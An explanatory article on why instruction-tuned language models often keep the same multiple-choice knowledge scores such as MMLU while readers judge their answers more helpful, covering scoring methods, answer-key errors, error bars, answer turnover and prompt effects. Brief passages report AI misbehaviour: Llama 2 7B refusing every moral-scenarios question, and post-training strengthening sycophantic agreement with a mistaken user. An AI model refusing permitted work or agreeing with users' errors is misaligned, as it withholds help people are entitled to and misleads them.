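# What unchanged knowledge-benchmark scores show about instruction-tuned language models

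## Knowledge tests, instruction tuning and judged helpfulness

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers call it a base model at this stage. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Post-training tends to make a large difference to how good people find the model's answers, but it often barely changes the model's scores on multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge.

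In some cases, post-training may change a model's manner without changing its knowledge. But that conclusion rests on two very different measurements. A knowledge test measures which of a few listed answers a model selects, while a helpfulness rating measures how a reader responds to a whole written reply.

### Knowledge benchmarks

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of factual questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The best known is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced to measure what models learn from their initial training on text. Its creators considered testing free-form writing but judged it too hard to score, so they chose multiple choice, which is simple to mark.

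MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination and for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. The test set has 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

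One anatomy question is about the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck. The options are the first pharyngeal arch (one of a series of tissue folds in the early embryo), the first and second arches, the second arch alone, and the second and third arches. A model gets the mark if it selects the last option, which is correct, and gets no extra credit for a good explanation.

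Hendrycks and colleagues recruited workers online who had no special training, and these workers scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the results of strong exam candidates where available and educated guesses otherwise. In 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions did little better than chance.

The hyoid question is close to pure recall, but many others in the set are not. Some mainly test reading. One history item quotes part of an 1884 speech by Otto von Bismarck about the insecurity of workers' lives, then lists four issues that might have prompted it. Others need calculation. In one biology item, one person in 400 has a cancer that appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, and the model must find the share of people who carry a single copy. Under the standard assumptions of population genetics,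 the variant's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20, and the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. A model could recall the formula and still get the arithmetic wrong.

GPT-3 had this weakness. It could complete the list of words that PEMDAS, the school acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, stands for, but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. It also scored higher on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%).

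Exam technique also affects MMLU scores. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing the right answer. The question format can matter too. The items on moral scenarios describe two actions and offer the four possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", and this format substantially lowered one model's score in the original study. A model can also lose marks by misreading a question. GPT-3 chose 23, the number of chromosome pairs, with 97.5% confidence when asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain. An MMLU score can therefore rise or fall without any change in the facts a model has stored.

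### Errors in the answer key

An estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) reached this figure in *Are We Done with MMLU?* by having 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The error rate varies widely by subject. In virology it was 57%, and the answer key was wrong in more than half of the faulty questions.

Some of the faulty questions refer to missing material, such as an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in the text. Others have two correct options. Still others have none, possibly because someone cut a five-option question down to four and dropped the right answer. Removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first in virology.

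These errors matter less when comparing two versions of one model, since both answer the same faulty questions. They still lower the maximum score that can be expected from knowledge alone. A model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5% if it got every faulty question wrong. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because the key can still give a sensible answer to an unclear question. A model may also have memorised the key. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which they took as a possible sign of memorisation.

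### Recall tests

A recall test gives no answer options, so the model has to produce the fact itself. Well-known examples are TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions; Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches; and PopQA, which covers people, places and works ranging from famous to obscure. A program usually marks the reply by comparing it with a list of accepted answers. Guessing rarely produces a correct answer. In this format, the model would have to answer the hyoid question by naming the second and third arches itself, which is harder than recognising them in a list.

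Recall tests also give less credit for general skill. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) distinguishes procedures from stored facts. A model that has learned modular arithmetic can solve any modular arithmetic problem, but it cannot work out an obscure fact it has not stored. The paper samples such facts from Wikidata, an open database, and DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications, and sorts them by how widely known their subjects are. MMLU combines both kinds of question in a single average.

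Recall tests are harder to interpret because a model can decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to outside sources, the model declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which accounts for both, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The net score alone would not have shown this change in the model's behavior.

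### MMLU in late 2026

The strongest models now score close to the ceiling on MMLU. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the rise from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which is above the estimate for human experts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits the record scores with a growth curve that levels off at 94%. The curve fits only slightly better than a straight line, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it is close to the maximum score that the error rate in the answer key would suggest.

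Developers have largely stopped reporting scores on the original English MMLU for their leading models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. It also cautions that a missing score does not prove a test is exhausted, since a developer may omit one for reasons of cost or positioning. The results table on OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no MMLU entry either.

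Translated versions of MMLU remain in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on Global MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages, and that Fable 5 scored 93.6%.

Harder tests have replaced the older ones, though scores on some of these are also nearing the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Scores are lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. OpenAI lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, but both models had access to tools, so these two scores are a poor guide to what a model has stored.

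Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, measures factual knowledge with its own test, AA-Omniscience (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

An unchanged score is informative only if the model had room to improve. If a model already scores 94% on MMLU, further training could add a lot of knowledge without changing its score. An unchanged score is harder to explain for a model at 50% or 60%.

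### Post-training

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three methods, which developers usually combine.

- **Instruction tuning**, also known as supervised fine-tuning, uses example requests paired with good responses. The model goes on predicting the next piece of text exactly as before, but the text now consists of requests and answers. It learns to treat what a user types as something to answer.
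- **Preference tuning** uses comparisons. People or AI judges see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements, and its scores then steer the training of the first. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs without the second model.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

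Instruction tuning adjusts the model towards a given response, one small piece of text at a time. Preference tuning works on whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Lambert associates instruction tuning mainly with format, and preference tuning mainly with style, along with a smaller gain in ability.

Lambert gives a base model and an assistant the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with the name George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that base model, replies with two sentences that name Bush as the president and give the dates of his two terms.

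Most readers would find the second reply far more useful, yet both contain the right name. A test that checked only for the name would score the two models equally. The example shows that replies based on the same piece of knowledge can differ greatly in usefulness, but a single, very easy question cannot show that the two models hold the same facts in general.

Researchers disagree about how generally this holds. The 2023 paper *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which states that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before post-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it what format to use with people. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour substantially, but considers the hypothesis wrong as a general account. Base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning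 begin to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

Lambert thinks post-training draws out abilities that the base model already has in some form. One example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute. Its second version kept most of the original pretraining but changed the post-training, and its average on a group of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. That average covers more than factual knowledge, so the gain need not reflect any new facts, but it is still evidence that post-training can raise benchmark scores.

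The amount of post-training matters too. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took about 147,000 processor-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. Lambert expects post-training's share of compute to keep growing, and thinks the "drawing out" account is likely to hold only for lighter forms of post-training. Instruction tuning on a modest set of examples is one of these lighter forms, and the contrast between helpfulness and knowledge scores is easiest to study there.

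### Judged helpfulness

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. A request for advice on sleeping better, for example, has many acceptable answers, and readers will disagree about which is best. Evaluators therefore tend to use paired comparison. A judge sees one request and two answers, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better answer or declares a tie.

AlpacaEval automates the judging by having an AI compare a model's answers to 805 fixed requests with a reference model's unchanging answers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public type any request they like, read replies from two anonymous models and vote.

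The usual summary of such comparisons is the win rate. With ties counting as half a win, the formula is:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of comparisons

Suppose a model's answers win 120 of 200 comparisons, tie 20 and lose 60. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (120 + 10) ÷ 200, or 65%. A model with no advantage over the reference would score about 50%. Some versions of AlpacaEval replace the count with the average probability that the judge assigns to a win, and adjust for the length of the answers.

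Arena compares many models without a single reference model, so it converts the votes into a rating for each model. If model A's rating exceeds model B's by *d* points, A's expected share of wins over B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected share of about 64%.

Both measures are relative. A win rate of 65% against a weak reference may be a worse result than 45% against a strong one, and neither figure gives the share of accurate answers. The results also depend on the mix of requests, because a set made up mostly of drafting and everyday advice will seldom require knowledge of an obscure fact.

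A vote also doesn't show why the judge preferred an answer. Lambert prints two answers to the question about sleep. The shorter one recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The longer one uses headings and lists and gives much the same advice, but it also suggests morning light, getting up when sleep will not come, and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. A judge who prefers the longer answer may do so for its layout, its extra advice or simply its length, which judges are known to favour. Perhaps both models could have given the extra advice, but only one was trained to offer it.

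One recent assistant can be judged more helpful than another while scoring almost the same on a knowledge test. Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by only 0.4 percentage points on Global MMLU, but its rating rose from 1572 to 1694 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long professional projects in which a panel of AI models compares the finished work and also marks it against set criteria. These results cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because two releases may differ at any stage of training and a knowledge score of 94% leaves little room for improvement. A cleaner comparison would apply both measurements to one base model before and after instruction tuning. If judges then preferred the tuned model's answers by a wide margin but its knowledge score stayed the same, it would remain to explain what had changed in the model.

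## How a multiple-choice score is computed and why it can stay the same

Evaluators usually score a multiple-choice test either by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options or by extracting its choice from a reply it writes. Both methods reduce the model's response to a single option, so a large change in how a model writes may have no effect on its score.

### Option-probability scoring

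A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In option-probability scoring, a program supplies the question and looks up how probable each option is as a continuation, without having the model write a reply.

If an option has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. These products quickly become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation used in lm-eval, the testing program they develop. For a question *x* and an option *a* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ:

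log P(*a* | *x*) = log p(*t*₁ | *x*) + log p(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log p(*t*ₘ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The program takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer and scores that answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer zero mean higher probabilities. With natural logarithms, −0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 41% and −2.6 to about 7%.

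*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to lay out the options. In the layout most familiar from MMLU, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the second, the prompt shows only the question, and the program compares the full text of each option as a possible continuation. For the question about the hyoid bone, it would compare "the second and third pharyngeal arches" with the three other phrases. The third is a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the program compares their full text. Evaluators often put five solved examples before the question, because a base model may not otherwise infer the task.

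Single letters need no correction for length, as *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for these tests, points out. Full-text options do, because every extra token lowers the total and so favours short answers. Biderman and colleagues describe three common corrections:

- **Token length:** log P(*a* | *x*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- **Byte length:** log P(*a* | *x*) ÷ number of bytes in *a*, which does not depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens
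- **Mutual information:** log P(*a* | *x*) − log P(*a*), where the second term is the option's log-probability without the question

Suppose one option is a single token with a log-probability of −2.0, and another has four tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −3.2. The uncorrected method picks the shorter option. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2.0 and −0.8, so the corrected method picks the longer one.

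The mutual information method removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes a version of it to address another problem, that different wordings of a correct answer compete for probability. For example, a model might divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" when only one of them is among the listed answers.

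### Generated-answer scoring

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and a program extracts the chosen option, puts it into a standard form, and compares it with the answer key (Verma, 2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*). Verma counts the extraction step as part of the benchmark, because different extraction rules can give the same text very different scores.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* to compare models before and after post-training. They asked the models to reason step by step and end with a line such as "Answer: B". They gave base models solved examples to teach the format, and stopped the output once an answer appeared because base models sometimes go on to start another question.

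Evaluators sometimes cannot choose their method. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies offer their models through online interfaces that do not return the probabilities.

The two methods can also give different answers for the same model. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) warns that first-token probabilities often don't match what a model writes. For example, a model may give B the highest probability of the four letters but answer D after working through the problem in writing.

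### Why the chosen option can stay the same

Option-probability scoring depends only on which option has the highest log-probability. Subtracting the same amount from every option's log-probability, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, keeps the options in the same order, so neither change can alter the model's answer.

Suppose a model gives the four letters log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9, −2.0 and −2.6 on a question. The table shows three separate changes to these values. The last column gives B's probability as a share of the total for the four letters.

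| Change | A | B | C | D | Answer | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −2.6 | B | 44% |
| Subtract 3 from each | −4.2 | −3.9 | −5.0 | −5.6 | B | 44% |
| Stretch the gaps by 1.5, keeping B fixed | −1.35 | −0.9 | −2.55 | −3.45 | B | 52% |
| Add 0.4 to A only | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −2.6 | A | 38% |

Subtracting 3 from each letter's log-probability divides its probability by about 20, so the four letters' combined probability falls from about 92% to less than 5%. The lost probability moves to other openings, such as "The" or "Let's". Instruction tuning could have this effect if it turned a model that answers with a bare letter into one that answers in sentences. The model's replies would differ greatly in style, but its score would stay the same.

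Stretching the gaps makes the model more confident in B without changing its answer.

Adding 0.4 to A does change the answer, because B was only 0.3 ahead. The four probabilities now add up to slightly more than 1, so the model's final step rescales them, which lowers every log-probability by about 0.14 and leaves A in front. A bias towards the letter A can therefore change a score even if the model's knowledge stays the same. On this question, the model gains a mark if A is correct and loses one if B is. The bias has no effect on questions where another option leads A by more than 0.4.

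Real improvements can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose C is correct and its log-probability rises from −2.0 to −1.6. Its share of the four-letter total rises from about 15% to 21%, but B is still the most probable answer, so the mark is still 0. Qian and colleagues make the same point about training in general. The correct answer can become steadily more probable, but the score doesn't change until that answer overtakes the others. They also test scores based on the probability of the correct answer, which do reflect gradual progress.

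This argument applies only when the program always takes the top option. Some evaluators let the model choose at random in proportion to its probabilities, and then stretching the gaps can change the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one third to one. Random choice gives an average score of two thirds. Always taking the more probable answer gives three quarters, because the model is then right on every question where its probability of being correct is above one half, and those are three quarters of the questions.

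An equal drop in every option's total log-probability can also change the answer if the score is corrected for length. Suppose a two-token option has a total of −2.0 and a five-token option has a total of −6.0. The averages per token are −1.0 and −1.2, so the short option wins. If both totals fall by 3, the averages become −2.5 and −1.8, and the long option wins. A tuned model that is less likely to begin its reply with any of the listed phrases could therefore give different answers under this method, even if its knowledge is the same. Single-letter options avoid this problem because they are all the same length.

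### What the score leaves out

In option-probability scoring, the model writes no reply, so the score cannot reflect a reply's length, layout, tone or clarity. It also does not reflect whether the model would explain the answer correctly, add a false claim after it, admit to being unsure, ask what the user meant or decline to answer.

A generated-answer score also depends on whether the model follows the required format and finishes within the length limit, and on its written reasoning, which may change the option it picks. The extractor takes only the letter and ignores the rest of the response, including any mistakes in the explanation before it.

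Compressed models can keep nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy while their free-form answers get worse. Compression usually stores a model's internal numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared several chat models with compressed versions of them. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 70B stayed within about 1% of the original's accuracy on tests such as MMLU. GPT-4 also rated the models' free-form answers to 80 two-part requests on a ten-point scale. The original averaged 7.43, the 8-bit version 7.06 and the 4-bit version 7.02.

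Dutta and colleagues also read the answers themselves. When a request asked for a story beginning with a given sentence, the 4-bit model did not begin with it. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective. Some of the smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. The multiple-choice score can fail to reflect worse answers after compression, just as it can fail to reflect the better answers that instruction tuning usually produces.

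### Error bars

A score that looks unchanged may still have moved by an amount too small for the test to detect. Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluators could have asked. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For questions marked right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

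Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. The MMLU test set in common use has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the original paper reported. A score of 70% on the full set has a standard error of about 0.39 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 69.2% to 70.8%. For the same score on a sample of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.45 points and the interval runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%.

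These figures assume that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test, and almost doubled it on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. Global MMLU also repeats its questions across languages, so the simple formula would probably make its scores look more precise than they are.

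Two versions of a model usually answer the same questions, so their answers can be compared question by question. Suppose a base model gets 9,829 questions right, or 70%. If instruction tuning then makes 700 of its right answers wrong and 700 of its wrong answers right, the score is still 70%.

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before tuning** | 9,129 | 700 |
| **Wrong before tuning** | 700 | 3,513 |

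The score is exactly the same, but 1,400 questions have a different result. Answer turnover, the share of questions that only one of the two versions gets right, is about 10%. The standard error of the change in score depends on this turnover:

standard error of the change = √((turnover − change²) ÷ *n*)

With turnover of 10% and no net change, the result is about 0.27 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give about 0.55 points, because it ignores that both versions answer mostly the same questions correctly.

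Even an exact tie is therefore compatible with a real difference of about half a point in either direction. By Miller's method, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about 0.75 points. With 1,000 questions and the same turnover, the change would have to be about 2.8 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

Failing to detect a change is also weaker evidence than showing that any change is small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible. Two models then count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. In the example above, the interval runs from −0.44 to +0.44 points, so the two versions would count as equivalent with a margin of one point. With 1,000 questions, the interval would run from about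 −1.6 to +1.6 points, which is too wide for that margin.

Singh calculates how many questions such a test needs to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference. With 14% turnover, which is typical for compressed models on MMLU, the test needs 2,164 questions for a margin of two points and 8,656 for a margin of one point. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found none for which a numerical margin had been set in advance.

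### Answer turnover in practice

When a model is compressed, many of its answers often change between right and wrong even though its score stays steady. Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy usually moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers changed in this way. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test in one MMLU subject, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

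Gains and losses balance closely even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer has only one right option among the three it can move to. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top option's lead over the runner-up, since a small disturbance is more likely to overturn a narrow lead. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the lead averaged 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit method, 13.2% of the model's wrong answers changed, against 5.0% of its right ones. The wrong answers that changed also landed on the correct option more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

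Instruction tuning is not a random disturbance, so its gains and losses need not balance in the same way. But the result shows that they can nearly cancel without a great coincidence.

Turnover alone does not show that knowledge has changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt. In five of its test configurations, turnover was at least five times the net change in score.

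Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate lasting changes from noise by asking each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics.

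Comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Cacioli's method also has limits. In a second comparison, between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the number of questions on which performance fell was no higher than random relabelling of the two versions could produce. Both comparisons were between finished assistants, so they do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

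### Guessing

Some right answers are lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many with a simple model, in which a language model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. If the observed score is *p*, the share it knows is:

share known = (*k* × *p* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

A model that scores 70% on four-option questions would know (4 × 0.70 − 1) ÷ 3, or 60%, of the answers. In every 100 questions, it would guess the other 40 and get 10 of them right.

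The estimate is rough, because models often have partial knowledge. If the model could rule out two options on every question it did not know, a score of 70% would mean it knew only 40% of the answers.

The correction cannot turn a flat score into a changed one, since equal scores give equal estimates. Guessing matters more for turnover. Suppose a model does not know the answers to the same 40% of questions before and after tuning, and guesses afresh among four options each time. By luck, 40% × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%, of all answers would go from right to wrong, and the same share would go from wrong to right. Turnover could then reach 15% with no change in knowledge, which is more than the 10% in the earlier example. Two versions of one model probably repeat many of their guesses, so the real figure should be lower.

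Harmon and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on a range of benchmarks. After correcting for luck, they found that between 6.7% and 8.5% of answers had gone from right to wrong, depending on model size. They also found gains from instruction tuning, particularly in mathematics.

Their correction may be too small. For a model that scores 70% both times, it allows for only 3% of questions going from right to wrong by luck, because it multiplies the share of lucky guesses (10%) by the overall error rate (30%) rather than by the 75% chance that a new guess is wrong. Some of the reported losses may therefore still be due to luck, and others could come from the different prompts used for base and tuned models. Harmon and colleagues caution that the new prompt may have failed to draw out an answer that seems lost, and that a gain may reflect better access to old knowledge.

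### Ceilings and floors

A weak model has little measurable knowledge to lose, just as a model near the top of MMLU has little room to improve. A score of 30% on four-option questions implies that the model can answer only about 7% of them without guessing.

Even a middling score may come mostly from questions that cannot show a change. Llama 3 scored 37% in Cacioli's test, but on 52% of the questions, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were both right all ten times or both wrong all ten times. Some of the questions they always missed may have been far too hard for models of that size, so a model could have learned something relevant to them without getting closer to the correct option.

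A score can also stay the same when a model learns facts the test doesn't ask about. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but learning about a local bus network or a recent software release would not change a model's score.

### Four explanations of a flat score

A flat score after instruction tuning has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

**Only presentation changed.** The tuned model uses the same facts as before but expresses them in a form that readers prefer. This explanation is closest to the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it fits the case in which all four letters become less probable by the same amount. If it is correct, judges should lose much of their preference for the tuned model when they compare answers of similar length and layout.

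**Knowledge is intact but used differently in conversation.** The model can still pick the correct option in a test, but tuning has changed when it gives that knowledge in its replies. It may include more relevant facts, decline more questions or agree with a mistaken user. For example, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training in Llama-3.1-8B left the components that retrieve an answer almost unchanged but strengthened those that carry the user's stated opinion. An exam question that contains no such opinion would not reveal this change.

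**Gains and losses cancel.** Tuning makes some facts easier for the model to produce and others harder, and the two effects are about equal. More answers should then switch between right and wrong after tuning than between repeated runs of a single version. The changes may also cluster by subject, as they did in Cacioli's comparison.

**The test could not detect the change.** The model's knowledge has changed, but the score was already near the maximum, the test had too few questions, the correct options did not become probable enough to be chosen, or the test did not cover the relevant facts. A larger, harder or broader test should then show a difference.

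The explanations predict different results when evaluators go beyond the overall score:

| Explanation | Same test, question by question | Recall test with neutral wording | Facts in conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only presentation changed | Little turnover beyond that of repeated runs | Little change | Much the same facts in a different form |
| Knowledge is intact but used differently | Little turnover beyond that of repeated runs | Little change if the prompt asks for a direct answer | More or fewer correct statements, refusals or concessions to a mistaken user |
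| Gains and losses cancel | Clearly more turnover than in repeated runs | Gains on some facts and losses on others | Better on some topics and worse on others |
| The test could not register the change | Few questions able to change, or too few questions to tell | A change if the test covers the affected facts and has room to show it | Possible change in either direction |

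## Experiments that change the scoring and keep the model fixed

One model scored 77% on a set of MMLU questions under one scoring method and 21% under another, although its knowledge was the same. Experiments like this measure how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. They matter when interpreting unchanged scores because a base model and its instruction-tuned version tend to answer differently, so a scoring method that suits one may not suit the other.

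### Four methods on the same questions

The two scores come from Verma, who gave 1,000 MMLU questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and scored it in four ways. Three of these used a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply.

| Prompt | What the program reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no solved examples | The choice in a written reply | 77.2% |
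| Chat template, five solved examples | The choice in a written reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five solved examples | The probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | The probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply | 21.1% |

The last score is worse than guessing. The program looked for the answer in the first token of the reply, but with the chat template the model did not reliably put it there, so Verma treats the result as a fault in the method. The other three scores are within two points of each other, and some of that difference could be chance in a sample of 1,000.

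The fault varied between models. The gap between scores from written replies and scores from letter probabilities after a chat template was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so evaluators cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount. Verma did not establish why the models differ. This is one practitioner's study of a few models, and the figures may not hold elsewhere, but other researchers have found the same kind of failure.

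### First tokens and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the choice in the written reply.

| Model | Questions where the two choices differ | Score from written reply | Score from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
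| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token score was lower than the written-reply score for every model, and the gap was largest for the two smaller Llama models. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the scores were only 0.8 points apart, even though the two methods gave different answers on 15.1% of questions. If an evaluator scored a base model by its first token and the tuned version by its written reply, many answers could change even if both versions had the same knowledge.

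When a model is scored on its written replies, a drop after tuning can come from refusals rather than lost knowledge. Llama 2 7B failed MMLU's entire moral scenarios subject when Wang and colleagues scored its text, because it refused every question. Its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each question.

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers of instruction-tuned models were also more stable than their first-token answers when researchers altered the prompts. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token answers already matched its written answers.

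In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) supply the opening words of the model's reply, ending in "my answer is:", and compare the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token. This reduces two kinds of error. Without the supplied words, a model may begin with a word such as "I" and name its choice later, or it may give a high probability to "A" only because it is about to write "A possible answer could be C".

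All eight models in the experiment were already instruction-tuned. On MMLU, prefilling raised the score of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, from 33.9% to 72.1% and moved it from last place to second. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, while Qwen-2-7B gained only 0.2 points. Cappelletti and colleagues also tried putting an explicit instruction in the prompt, which raised Gemma-2-9B's score to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

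Instruction tuning can make first-token scoring less suitable by narrowing the ways a reply begins. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tuned version gave a probability of 0.995 to a single opening token, while the base version spread its probability more widely. The tuned version solved nearly as many problems when it was forced to begin with a less likely token, so the probability of an opening token was a poor guide to whether the answer would be right.

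### When the options have almost no probability

If the log-probabilities of all four letters fall by the same amount, the chosen option stays the same, but in real models they may fall by different amounts. Once nearly all the probability has moved to other tokens, the ranking of the four letters may have little to do with the model's answer.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a forecasting task. Each prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question with four lettered options, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The only permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question before making its forecast. The median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

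The scoring program can still rescale such tiny values and return a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader got right from those it got wrong, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62.

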